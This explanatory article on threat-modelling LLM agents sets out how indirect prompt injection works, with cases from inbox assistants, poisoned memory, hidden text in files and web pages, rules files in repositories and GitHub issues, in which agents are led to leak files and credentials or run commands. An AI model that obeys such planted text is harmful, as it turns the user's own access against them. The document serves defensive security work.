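# Threat modelling for LLM agents: which inputs expose them to attack

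## What an LLM agent reads, and how reading can be attacked

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a sequence of text and predicts how it continues. An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which are functions that let it search the web, open a file, send an email or execute a command. Unlike a plain chatbot, which can only answer, an agent can act, and to do so usefully it has to read material that neither its user nor its developer wrote. The people who wrote it may be able to influence what the agent does next. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection when someone does it on purpose.

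Threat modelling means working out in advance what in a system is worth protecting, who might attack it, and how. For an LLM agent, much of this work is going through everything the agent reads and asking who could have written it.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An email assistant runs on the same loop. Suppose its user asks it to summarize the new messages in an inbox.

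1. The agent program, which is ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The program sends the prompt to the model, which generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.
3. The response is either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. Here the model requests the tool that lists recent emails.
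4. The program runs the tool and appends the tool output, in this case the text of the emails, to the prompt.
5. The program sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user. A long task can take hundreds of tool calls.

The context window is the single sequence the model receives before each step. Bolin uses the term for the maximum length of that sequence, and most people use it for both. A stranger's words enter the context window at step 4. The user has done nothing careless, and the stranger needed only an email address to write to.

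Text stays in the context window after the agent first reads it. Codex begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, and it includes the earlier messages and tool calls again when the user sends another message. So an email that the assistant fetched for a summary is still in the context window when the user later asks for a reply to somebody else. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the email's influence may survive in that version too.

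*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) turned this everyday task into a public contest. In the easiest level, a simulated user asked an assistant to summarise the two most recent emails, the second of which the contestant had written. The contestant tried to make the assistant send an email the user had not asked for, but could not change the user's request or see the assistant's answer. In the harder levels, the user asked a question instead and a search program picked the ten most relevant emails, so the contestant's email had to rank among those ten to have any effect. In the hardest level, the contestant had to make the assistant send out a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Against two small models from 2024, roughly 3,000 of the contestants' 208,095 distinct emails got past the defences and triggered the email-sending tool.

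### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

*Prompt injection* covers any case in which text from an untrusted party displaces the instructions the model was supposed to follow. *AgentVisor* (2026) gives a compact way to separate the two main kinds. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's next tool call is

T = A(S, U, H, C)

where S is the developer's instruction, U the user's request, H the history of earlier steps and C the content the agent has retrieved from outside. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user and adds hostile text to U, for instance to talk a shop's assistant out of the limits its developer set. In indirect prompt injection U is honest and the attacker adds text to C. The history matters as well, since content that arrives as C in one step is part of H in the next.

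Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant and other systems. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model.

Usage still varies. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term "prompt injection" only when a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes both direct and indirect injection and distinguishes them by what the attacker needs. Direct injection requires "query access", while indirect injection requires "resource control", the ability to change a document or web page that the model will later take in.

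Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often confuse the terms. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model past its own safety training, so that it produces material its provider has forbidden. The software developer Willison (2024) wrote *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* to protest at the confusion. Willison's definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, count an attack as prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. NIST classifies jailbreaking under direct attacks, so its scheme does not match Willison's.

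The useful distinction between jailbreaks and indirect injection for a threat model is who is harmed. A user works against the model's provider in a jailbreak, while an outsider works against the user in indirect injection. A model that never breaks a content rule can still forward a user's mail to a stranger, because forwarding mail is an ordinary task for an email assistant. The two attacks can also occur together, when injected text includes a jailbreak.

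### The usual attacker

Studies of indirect injection mostly assume the same rather weak attacker. In *CounterSteer* (2026), the attacker controls only the content that reaches the model through tool results. The attacker does not control the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the tool descriptions or the model's settings, and cannot run code on the servers. *AgentSecBench* (2026) makes nearly the same assumptions, with a benign user request and no tampering with the model's weights or training data. An attack is possible even if the model has no bad intentions of its own, as long as it behaves somewhat unpredictably and an adversary supplies part of what it observes.

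Such an attacker never has to contact the agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker must be able to place content somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a database record. This is dangerous because, as *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out, agents often have access to things the attacker lacks, such as the victim's local files, stored credentials and internal services.

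According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), injected text can change which tool the model selects, what values it fills in, and how it interprets the results of earlier calls. *CounterSteer* ranks the outcomes by severity. The worst is a call in which the attacker chooses both the tool and the content, as when the inbox assistant mails a document to an outsider. The next is a legitimate call with a corrupted value, as when a reply the user wanted goes to the wrong address. The third is contamination, where the injected text leaks into a call the attacker was not targeting. *CounterSteer* records contamination but does not count it as a compromise. That rule is reasonable for a benchmark, but a company whose agent writes to customers might well take a harsher view.

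Researchers assume limits on this attacker that may not hold in a real deployment. For example, if the agent uses a plug-in from an outside publisher, that publisher writes the tool's description, which goes into the context window with the rest of the agent's input.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on applications that query databases in the language SQL. A careless web application builds a query by inserting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, so a visitor who knows the syntax can write input that ends the data early and starts a new command. Willison (2025), who popularised the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, explains in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that the name was chosen because developers build LLM applications in the same way, by joining trusted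 instructions to untrusted input. NIST likewise calls the cause "a similar flaw".

They are right about the cause, but SQL injection has a fix that does not carry over to LLM agents. With a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a gap in it (find every message whose sender is *blank*) and passes the visitor's input to the database separately. The database takes the structure of the command only from the programmer's template and compares the input, whatever it contains, with the senders on file, so no input can become part of the command.

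A language model reads the developer's instruction, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence, and predicts what follows from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that under the hood "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers mark the parts with roles and train models to give some roles more weight than others, but research that Willison summarised in 2026 found that models also judge a text's role by its style.

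A further difficulty is that the email has to affect the application's output, since a summary that didn't depend on the email's words would be useless. Telephone companies once carried their control tones on the same line as callers' voices, and they dealt with the resulting fraud by moving the tones to a separate channel. Bruce Schneier, in a passage that Willison quotes, argues that an LLM's data and commands cannot be separated in this way, because the effect of data on behaviour is what makes the system powerful.

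A team that treats prompt injection like SQL injection will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and will probably settle for a filter. David C warns in particular against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Detecting such an attack is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

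In a 2026 test that Willison reported, none of 720 attack attempts across 72 scenarios worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode. But failed attacks cannot establish that a defence will hold for every possible input, including those nobody has thought of. A parameterised query does provide that guarantee against SQL injection. OpenAI expects its defences to reduce the risk considerably, but has described deterministic guarantees as "challenging", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

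### The confused deputy

David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a comparison meant to replace the one with SQL injection. The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short story, nearly true by Hardy's description, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

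Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. The company authorised it to write the statistics, and whoever ran the compiler authorised it to write the debugging output. The compiler had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file. Checking file names would not have helped much, because other sensitive files were in the same directory and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy favoured using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without permission to write to the billing records would have no capability for them to give.

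An inbox assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It acts with its user's authority over the mailbox while reading text from people who have no such authority. Tymshare's programmers could have changed the compiler so that every write used the right authority, but a language model has no dependable record of whose words led to which tool call, so it cannot match each request to the right authority. This is the reason for the word "inherently". David C concludes that it is "very possible" that no complete fix will ever exist, but this rests on how current models work, so a different kind of model could overturn it.

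The resulting advice is to assume that some attacks will get through and to limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model. On this view, an injection in the worst case amounts to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools, and an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This simple rule would severely limit an assistant. After reading a stranger's email, it could no longer search the rest of the mailbox or send anything in the user's name, because the stranger can do neither, and many people would want an assistant for those functions.

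### The parts of a threat model

A threat model identifies the assets to protect, the possible attackers, the routes they could use, the consequences of a successful attack, and the controls against it. For the inbox assistant, the assets include the contents of the mailbox and the ability to write in the user's name. Anyone who can email the user is a possible attacker, and the routes are the parts of an email that the tool returns, including the subject line. The consequences could include a leaked document or a summary that misleads the user. Controls might include adding a confirmation step before any message is sent, or giving the assistant no sending tool at all.

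A trust boundary is a place where data passes from a less trusted party or component to a more trusted one. The UT Austin course slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* draw the boundary at the model's context, where trusted instructions and untrusted data meet. In the loop above, the email crosses this boundary at step 4, when the program appends the tool output to the prompt.

The other two terms are *source* and *sink*. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an action or disclosure that does harm if the attacker controls it. OpenAI borrows the terms from conventional security engineering to show that an attacker needs both. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and can only show text to its user has a source but little that could serve as a sink. Adding a tool that sends email would give an attacker a much more useful sink.

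OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects that some customers will lie and that the worker will sometimes believe them, so the payment software caps the refund whatever the worker decides. The cap is at the sink, and it works even if nobody recognises the lie. Sinks also differ in how reversible their effects are. In the Texas slides' example, a saved checkpoint can restore a file that a coding agent has deleted, but nobody can recall a secret key once the agent has uploaded it.

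The threat model should also include the user's request. OpenAI advises users against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent. If the user asked only for a summary, software or a person can notice that a call to the tool that sends email is out of place, but the same call could be part of the task if the user asked the agent to deal with whatever has come in.

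## Listing the inputs and who can write to each

An inventory of inputs is a table with one row for each input channel, which is any route by which text, files, media or messages enter the context window. The most important column lists the channel's writers, meaning everyone who can put content into it, directly or through someone else. A team makes the inventory before choosing defences, because it can't decide what to restrict until it knows which channels strangers can write to.

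### The procedure

1. Draw the data flow. Trace a request from the user's message to the final answer and mark every component the data passes through. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends diagrams that show what happens at each hop, together with written assumptions about how people will use the system. Once somebody has written down "only staff can upload files", somebody else can check it.
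2. List every input channel. A good starting point is the prompt itself: log everything the agent program sends to the model during a few ordinary tasks, and account for each piece of text. This tends to turn up material that users never see, such as tool descriptions and notes from earlier sessions.
3. For each channel, record who can write to it, when the agent reads it, whether a person sees the same content, and whether the system keeps it for later sessions.
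4. Give the channel the trust level of its least trusted writer.
5. Follow what the agent writes. If it saves a summary or a database row that an agent will read later, add that as a new channel and return to step 3. Stop when a pass adds no new rows.

A 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant shows why timing and visibility need their own columns. In *Every Component Passed Review*, the security architect Schneider describes how researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated the flaw with one email, which nobody had to open. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail days later, Copilot retrieved the message with the others, and hidden text in it caused private email content to leak. The user would not have seen that text even after opening the email. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its servers.

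Schneider's main point about the diagram is that the danger was in the path from one component to the next, which a list of components doesn't show. Each component would have passed a review on its own: the mail system authenticated its input, the search component filtered what it fetched, access controls protected the model, and the tools were on an approved list.

### Trust follows the writer

How far an agent should trust a piece of content depends on who could have written it, regardless of where it is stored. A company protects its inbox with passwords, but anyone who has the address can send messages to it. Its ticket system holds complaints in customers' own words, and its shared drive holds suppliers' contracts and applicants' CVs. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how an attacker places content on the victim's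 own system, where one of the agent's tools will fetch it.

Internal storage can expose an agent to attack, even though trusting it has served security teams well. They trust it because access controls keep outsiders from logging in and scanners check incoming files for malicious code. But access controls only determine who may open or deliver a file, and an ordinary English paragraph contains no code for a scanner to find.

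*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, from April 2026, ranks the parties an agent deals with by authority: the developer, then the operator (the business that runs the agent), then the user, and last the environment, which includes everything the tools return. According to the survey, most implementations implicitly treat the environment as highly trusted. The survey calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every tool-layer attack it covers to this inversion.

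A channel with many writers should be trusted only as much as its least trusted writer. If forty employees and one outside guest can edit a folder, the agent should treat the whole folder as if the guest had written it, since the model gets no reliable record of who wrote which sentence. The same applies to a reputable website with a comment section. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) warns that an assistant that has come to regard a site as authoritative may also give extra weight to its visitors' comments. Where software can reliably tell the writers apart, it is better to split the channel into two rows, such as one for mail from verified colleagues and one for all other mail.

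Anything the agent derives from its inputs inherits their level. For a derived item D, such as a summary, a note or a database row:

trust(D) = the lowest trust(x) among all x in the context window when the agent wrote D

Suppose the context window holds the user's request, three emails from colleagues and one web page by a stranger. Any summary the agent then writes gets the same trust level as the stranger's page. This is pessimistic, because the page may not have affected the summary, but nobody can reliably tell afterwards which words shaped it. A summary can also be more misleading than its source, because it no longer looks like a stranger's text. In Schneider's example, a summary produced in one user's session on Tuesday becomes context for another user on Friday.

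Messages between agents need the same treatment, but published advice differs on how far to trust them. The survey gives a fellow agent "role-bound" trust, which depends on its job, while Schneider trusts it only as much as its least trustworthy input. In Schneider's customer-service example, a triage agent reads whatever customers write and passes requests to an agent that can move money. If the second agent trusts the first because of its role, it will treat a customer's words as if they came from a fellow agent. Schneider's rule is safer, and it follows directly from inheritance.

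Inheritance soon makes almost everything untrusted. After one web search, every note the agent writes is treated as if a stranger had written it. This restricts what the agent can do, and teams that enforce the rule with software labels have to decide how much restriction to accept. The rule is less restrictive than it looks, though, because the trust level limits only what content may authorise, and the agent can still use the content as information. A supplier's invoice is the best evidence of what the supplier charges, but it shouldn't be enough to authorise payment. A person can also raise an item's trust level by reading and approving it, provided that they see the same content as the agent.

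The rule can also set the level too high. An attacker may have taken over a colleague's account, or the colleague may be dishonest, so the level in the table is best read as an upper limit.

### Stored memory

Inheritance matters most for memory. Many assistants save notes about their user's preferences, contacts and projects, and read them again in later sessions. A sentence the agent read on a stranger's web page can reappear weeks later looking like something the user asked for. MITRE's *Memory* entry explains that assistants add to memory during normal conversation, so an attacker who can inject text into the conversation can add to memory too. The related *Thread* entry covers text that stays in a long chat thread, where it may affect several people if they share the thread.

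Memory poisoning attacks are hard to investigate because no single session contains evidence of both the planting and the harm. The survey, which sorts attacks by the time between the two, classes them as "cross-session". The planting looks like an ordinary write to memory, and the harm begins with an ordinary read. An investigator who has only the log of the session that went wrong will see the agent following a saved preference.

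In 2026, researchers at Cisco published a detailed case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which keeps notes in memory files on the user's computer. The version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of those files into the system prompt, the part of the context window that holds the agent's basic instructions. An outsider could write to the files by supplying a software package that the user's project relied on. Once the user approved the installation, the package could change the memory of every project on the machine, and the changes survived a reboot. When the researchers asked the altered agent where to keep an API key, a credential that programs use to identify themselves, it recommended putting the key directly in the project's source code and gave no warning. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco's Idan Habler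 describes how one poisoned memory can spread to other users and to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. That lowered the authority of the memory files but did not change who could write to them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and therefore any script running as that user. It also said that users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

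This is the wrong way to assign trust under the writer rule, since the script runs under the user's name but somebody else wrote it. Still, Anthropic's position isn't unreasonable, because code that runs with the user's permissions can do plenty of damage without touching the agent's memory. The case is also only partial evidence about indirect prompt injection, because this attacker had to run a program, while the usual attacker supplies only text. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a post for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, one of the Cisco researchers calls the change the right fix for the path they found. The post also raises the question of how many other agents still trust their memory, summaries and local settings by default.

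*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026) describes an attacker closer to the usual one. CybersecAsia reported that a single email could make a personal agent store a false fact, conceal the change and rely on it in later answers or actions. The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that keeps standing instructions between sessions. In an inventory, the memory row can therefore have no higher a trust level than the email row.

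Businesses have also tried to plant memories in ordinary people's assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this in links in email traffic. They came from 31 real companies, one of which sold security products. The links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar share links. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked it to summarize the content and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft did not measure how many assistants stored the memory, though it reports that success varied between products and over time. It has added protections to Copilot, including filters for known injection patterns and a page where users can view and delete saved memories, and it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours.

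When many users share one memory, each user can write records that the agent may use when serving the others. The survey cites MINJA, a 2025 attack that used only ordinary queries to insert its records into the agent's memory, with a 98.2% success rate. That rate measures insertion alone, and an inserted record does harm only if the agent later retrieves it and acts on it.

With Schneider's checklist, a team can check whether tool output can reach its agent's long-term memory without validation, and whether each stored memory has a record of its source. If a memory has no such record, the only safe assumption is that an untrusted party wrote it.

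### A worked example

The inventory below is for a fictional company's office assistant, which answers questions, drafts replies and arranges meetings. In the inventory, a *stranger* is someone who has neither an account at the company nor a contract with it.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | Does a person see the same content? | Kept for later sessions? | Can a stranger write to it? |
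|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer instructions | The company's developers | Every step | The developers do, but the user doesn't | Yes | No |
| Tool descriptions | The developers and the suppliers of plug-ins | Every step | Seldom | Yes | No, but an outside supplier can |
| Requests the user types | The user | When the user sends them | Yes | In the chat history | No |
| Text that the user pastes or a link fills in | Whoever wrote the text or the link | When the user sends it | Only if the user reads it through | In the chat history | Yes |
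| Email | Anyone who has the address | When a task involves mail | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar | Anyone who can send an invitation | When a task involves the schedule | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Shared files | Employees, guests, and the authors of outside files that employees save | When a search finds them | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Meeting recordings | Everyone who speaks or shares a screen, including outside guests | When someone asks about the meeting | Attendees heard it, but few read the transcript | Yes | Yes |
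| Web search | Anyone who publishes a page or comments on one | When the agent searches | No, the user sees only the answer | In the chat history | Yes |
| Memory | The user, and the writers of anything in the context window when the agent saves a note | When a session starts | Only if the user opens the memory settings | Yes | Yes |

A stranger can write to seven of the ten channels, although an employee has to save the outside file and the agent has to save the memory. Both steps are routine, and people don't think of them as security decisions, so they are not much of a barrier.

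The chat box takes up two rows because, as Microsoft's case shows, its text can come from the user or from whoever wrote a link that fills it in. The model can't tell the two kinds of request apart, but the application can record how the text arrived. Merging the rows would mean trusting the user's own requests no more than a stranger's, which would leave almost no one whose instructions the agent could follow.

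Tool descriptions are left out of the count only because of how the example defines a stranger. The agent reads them at every step, so a change to one could affect every task. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* entry covers attackers who alter a tool already in use, including its description.

Design decisions can reduce the number of channels that strangers can write to. If the assistant saved a memory only when the user typed it into a settings page, strangers could no longer write to its memory. The calendar could refuse invitations from unknown senders. But email will stay open to strangers at any company that wants to hear from new customers. The number of channels doesn't measure how much damage an attack through each one could do, which depends on the tools and data the agent can reach.

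### What the published checklists cover

A team could start from a published checklist, the best known being OWASP's two top-ten lists. The OWASP (2026) list for LLM applications ranks prompt injection first and now extends that entry to injections that persist in memory. Another entry, Hidden Context Exposure, now includes tool descriptions and retrieved policy text as well as the system prompt, so it is a useful reminder of channels that users never see.

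According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the editors checked a vote of practitioners, which counted for three-quarters of the ranking, against 7,714 recorded incidents. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten. OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be so, but successful injections that nobody noticed would also be missing from the record.

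The LLM list treats a model as one component of an application. It refers readers to the OWASP (2025) list for agentic applications if the model acts through tools and carries memory between sessions. The agentic list adds entries for memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, failures that cascade from one agent to the next, and people who approve requests out of fatigue. Most teams with an agent need both lists. Schneider calls the agentic list, used alone, "a checklist with no map". Neither list is organised by input channel, so a team could tick off all twenty entries without finding out that guests can edit its shared drive.

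Schneider's map divides an agent into five zones: inputs, planning, tools, memory, and messages between agents. It is good for following an attack from one zone to another, but less suited to an inventory because it treats every input, including user prompts, as untrusted. Although that is a prudent default, a threat model needs to distinguish the user's typed request from a stranger's email.

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, is organised by attackers' goals and techniques. It is most useful for describing an incident in terms other teams will recognise. For example, Microsoft labelled its "Summarize with AI" case with the ATLAS entries for prompt injection and memory poisoning. ATLAS describes attackers' behaviour in general, so each company still has to match the techniques to its own channels.

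The survey comes closest to supplying the writer column. It distinguishes six kinds of actor (developer, operator, user, fellow agent, supplier and environment) and describes an attacker by four attributes:

- *Position*: an outsider who can only plant content, a user with limited access, or someone in the supply chain.
- *Knowledge*: how much the attacker knows of the system, from its visible inputs and outputs up to full access.
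- *Goal*: to extract private data, to alter the agent's behaviour, or to disrupt it.
- *Persistence*: a single attempt or a long campaign.

In the office assistant's email row, a typical attacker is an outsider who sees little of the system and wants private data. A plug-in supplier has a different position and probably different knowledge of the system, so the same defence may not stop both.

The survey also shows how a shared label can mislead. Its comparison puts two real incidents under the same OWASP label, Insecure Plugin Design, although they need different defences. Checking where plug-ins come from addresses the first, in which a plug-in secretly copied outgoing email. Isolating tool output addresses the second, in which a project file led GitHub's Copilot to run code. A threat model that cites OWASP numbers should also include the year, because Invicti lists this label's number,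 LLM07, as System Prompt Leakage in the 2025 edition and Misinformation in the 2026 one.

The survey's counts deserve some caution because one person sorted all the papers. The survey places 116 papers on a grid of seven system layers and four time spans, and only 9 of the 144 placements combine the upper layers (multi-agent coordination, suppliers and governance) with the slowest attacks. It also finds no benchmark that tests attacks across sessions. Its theorem that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack at another is close to true by definition, because it assumes that the defence observes only one layer and that the attack leaves no trace there.

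Many security teams use STRIDE, a list of six general threat types such as spoofing and tampering. Shostack + Associates' *PHANTOM-B* offers a similar memory aid for the LLM parts of a system, because STRIDE may miss threats specific to them. It keeps STRIDE for the system as a whole.

### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to model only the chat box. A team types hostile requests into it, sees the assistant refuse them, and concludes that it has tested for prompt injection. In the office example, this test covers two of the ten rows and misses email.

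Input can arrive through the user's own controls without coming from the user. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the firm Manifold Security showed in July 2026 that other browser extensions could trigger built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, because it did not check whether a click was genuine. Those tasks could read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, and they ran silently if the user had switched on a mode called "Act without asking". Few teams would have thought to list other extensions among the things that can write to the agent's inputs.

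Vague entries in the writer column are also a problem. "Internal", for example, describes where documents are stored and leaves out the job applicants and suppliers whose documents are on the drive. It is better to name specific groups of people and ask how someone joins each one.

Teams also let the inventory go out of date. Every new plug-in adds at least two channels, its description and its output. A supplier can also change a description after the company has approved it. Schneider therefore advises pinning the approved version so that any later change is noticeable.

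Finally, teams remove hostile content from its source but forget the copies. Deleting a hostile email does not remove any summary or memory the agent has already made from it. The inventory should therefore record which channels feed which others, so that whoever deletes the email knows where else to look.

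## Imported files, web pages, code and plug-ins

Shared files and web pages pass through several pieces of software before a model reads them. That software can include text hidden from people and omit some of the text they see. An agent may also load some of the text in code repositories and plug-ins as instructions.

### From a file to the context window

A language model works on text, so a program has to convert a PDF or Word document to text first. When an agent searches a large collection of documents, the usual process has five steps.

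1. A parser extracts the text from each file.
2. A second program splits the text into chunks, often a few paragraphs long.
3. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores the numbers with the chunk and an identifier for the file.
4. When the user asks a question, the system turns the question into numbers in the same way and retrieves the chunks that match it most closely.
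5. The system puts the question and the retrieved chunks into the prompt.

This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. *FlexRAG* (2025), a toolkit for building such systems, treats extraction and splitting as steps done before any search. *Application Of Large Language Models For The Extraction Of Information* (2025) applies the whole process to technical documents about particle accelerators.

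As with the email in the Copilot case, the agent can retrieve a hostile file that nobody has opened, provided one chunk of it resembles a question somebody asks. Splitting a file into chunks separates each passage from its surroundings, so the model may receive a paragraph written by an outside supplier without the cover page that names the supplier. The accelerator system keeps a file identifier with every chunk, so software can look up where the chunk came from. Without an identifier, the writer column of the inventory can't be applied to individual passages.

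The text an agent extracts from a file can differ from what a person sees when opening it. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) compared the output of common extraction programs with the visible content of Word, PowerPoint and Excel files. It found 31 kinds of content for which at least one program's output differed from what a person would see. For 19 of them, the program returned text that a reader would not see, such as speaker notes, hidden slides and hidden spreadsheet rows. Most people use these features for ordinary reasons.

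In the other 12, the program dropped text that a person reading the file would see. Some Word extractors leave out headers, footers and footnotes, so a manager and an agent could read the same contract and only the manager would know about the exception in footnote 4. Anyone who approves a file for the agent therefore has to read the extracted text, and even that check may not cover pictures and scans inside the file.

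Web pages can also contain text that an agent receives but a person viewing the page doesn't see. An HTML comment, for example, is a note in a page's source that browsers don't display. Programmers often use such comments, and an agent that receives the source receives them too.

### Documents and web pages

In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work. Two days later, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, showed that a document could make the agent leak the user's files. The attacker could be anyone able to get a file into a folder that the user had connected to Cowork. The document contained text that a person would be unlikely to notice, which made the agent upload files from the folder to the attacker's own Anthropic account. According to The Decoder, the document could pose as a skill, a package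 of instructions for agents that people were already sharing online.

To prevent such leaks, Cowork could contact only the domains on an approved list. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that this didn't help because the list included Anthropic's own API, where an attacker can also have an account. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access. PromptArmor says that researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Claude's chat product and that Anthropic had left it unfixed.

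The Cowork attack needed a user to save a file, but in a case described in *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), the attacker's text entered automatically. A company had set up Jira, its internal issue tracker, to import support tickets from the public. An attacker could file a ticket, wait for an employee to have an agent look through Jira, and get the agent to copy access credentials into a public comment. An inventory that listed only employees as Jira's writers would have missed this risk, because the public wrote tickets in a separate system that fed into Jira.

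Web pages are harder to check than files because the user often doesn't choose them. The agent searches, reads some of the results and gives the user an answer. A page can also change between visits, so a check in the morning may not cover what the agent fetches in the afternoon.

### Code repositories

A code repository holds a project's files and their history. On GitHub, the largest host, it also has issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Nakibly and Babo (2026) point out in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that these parts have different writers and readers. The maintainers write the README, which introduces the project, and visitors' agents read it. Anyone with a GitHub account can write an issue, and the maintainers' agents read it. The table extends their comparison to two more channels.

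| Channel | Who can write to it | Whose agent reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and documentation | The maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | Mostly visitors' agents | When the agent explores the project |
| Issues, pull requests and comments | On a public project, usually anyone with an account | The maintainers' agents | Often automatically, as soon as someone posts |
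| Dependencies (outside packages the code relies on) | The maintainers of each package | The agent of anyone who installs them | During installation, testing or debugging |
| Settings and rules files | The maintainers, and contributors whose changes they accept | The agent of anyone who opens the project | Often at the start of a session |

The last row deserves particular attention. Many coding agents look for files in the project that describe how to work on it, such as which commands to run and which style to follow, and load them as instructions. *Agentic AI and Security* notes that coding tools usually read project configuration without informing the user. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, write the first prompt of a session as

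I₀ = P_sys ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user

where ⊕ joins pieces of text, P_sys is the agent's system prompt, P_sr the skills and rules, and P_user the request. If a developer copies a stranger's repository and the agent loads its rules file, the stranger has written part of P_sr. The text then comes before the user's request and looks like configuration. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) reports that, according to the security firm Check Point, attackers have begun planting such files because agents load them again in every session.

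#### Attacks in issues and pull requests

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from 2026, for real attacks. Their software picked out text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives, two language models screened it, and people reviewed what was left. They found 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI agents, of which 43 were attacks. Two thirds of the 2,281 items came from projects coordinating their own agents. Many of the others set the language or format of AI-written reviews, or asked contributors' agents to leave certain sections alone.

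Of the 43 attack texts in the census, 24 addressed a specific agent that the targeted project ran, usually the one that sorts new issues. Nine named tools or output fields that appear only in the project's workflow files, so the attackers had evidently read those files. The most common goal was stealing credentials, with 19 attacks. Another 16 tried to make the agent do work for the attacker, and eight tried to dictate its verdict, for example that an issue had passed screening. The true number of attacks must be higher, because the census left out visible instructions and anything in code or settings files.

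In December 2025, Rein Daelman of Aikido Security demonstrated that anyone who filed an issue in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent, could get the project's agent to run commands. The demonstration exposed the repository's Gemini key, its GitHub token and access tokens for Google Cloud. SmarterArticles reports that Google patched the flaw within four days. Four of the 43 attacks in the census targeted the same repository between March and August 2026. The text of 34 of the 43 attacks was still intact in November 2026, some of it in issues that maintainers had closed, since closing an issue doesn't delete its contents.

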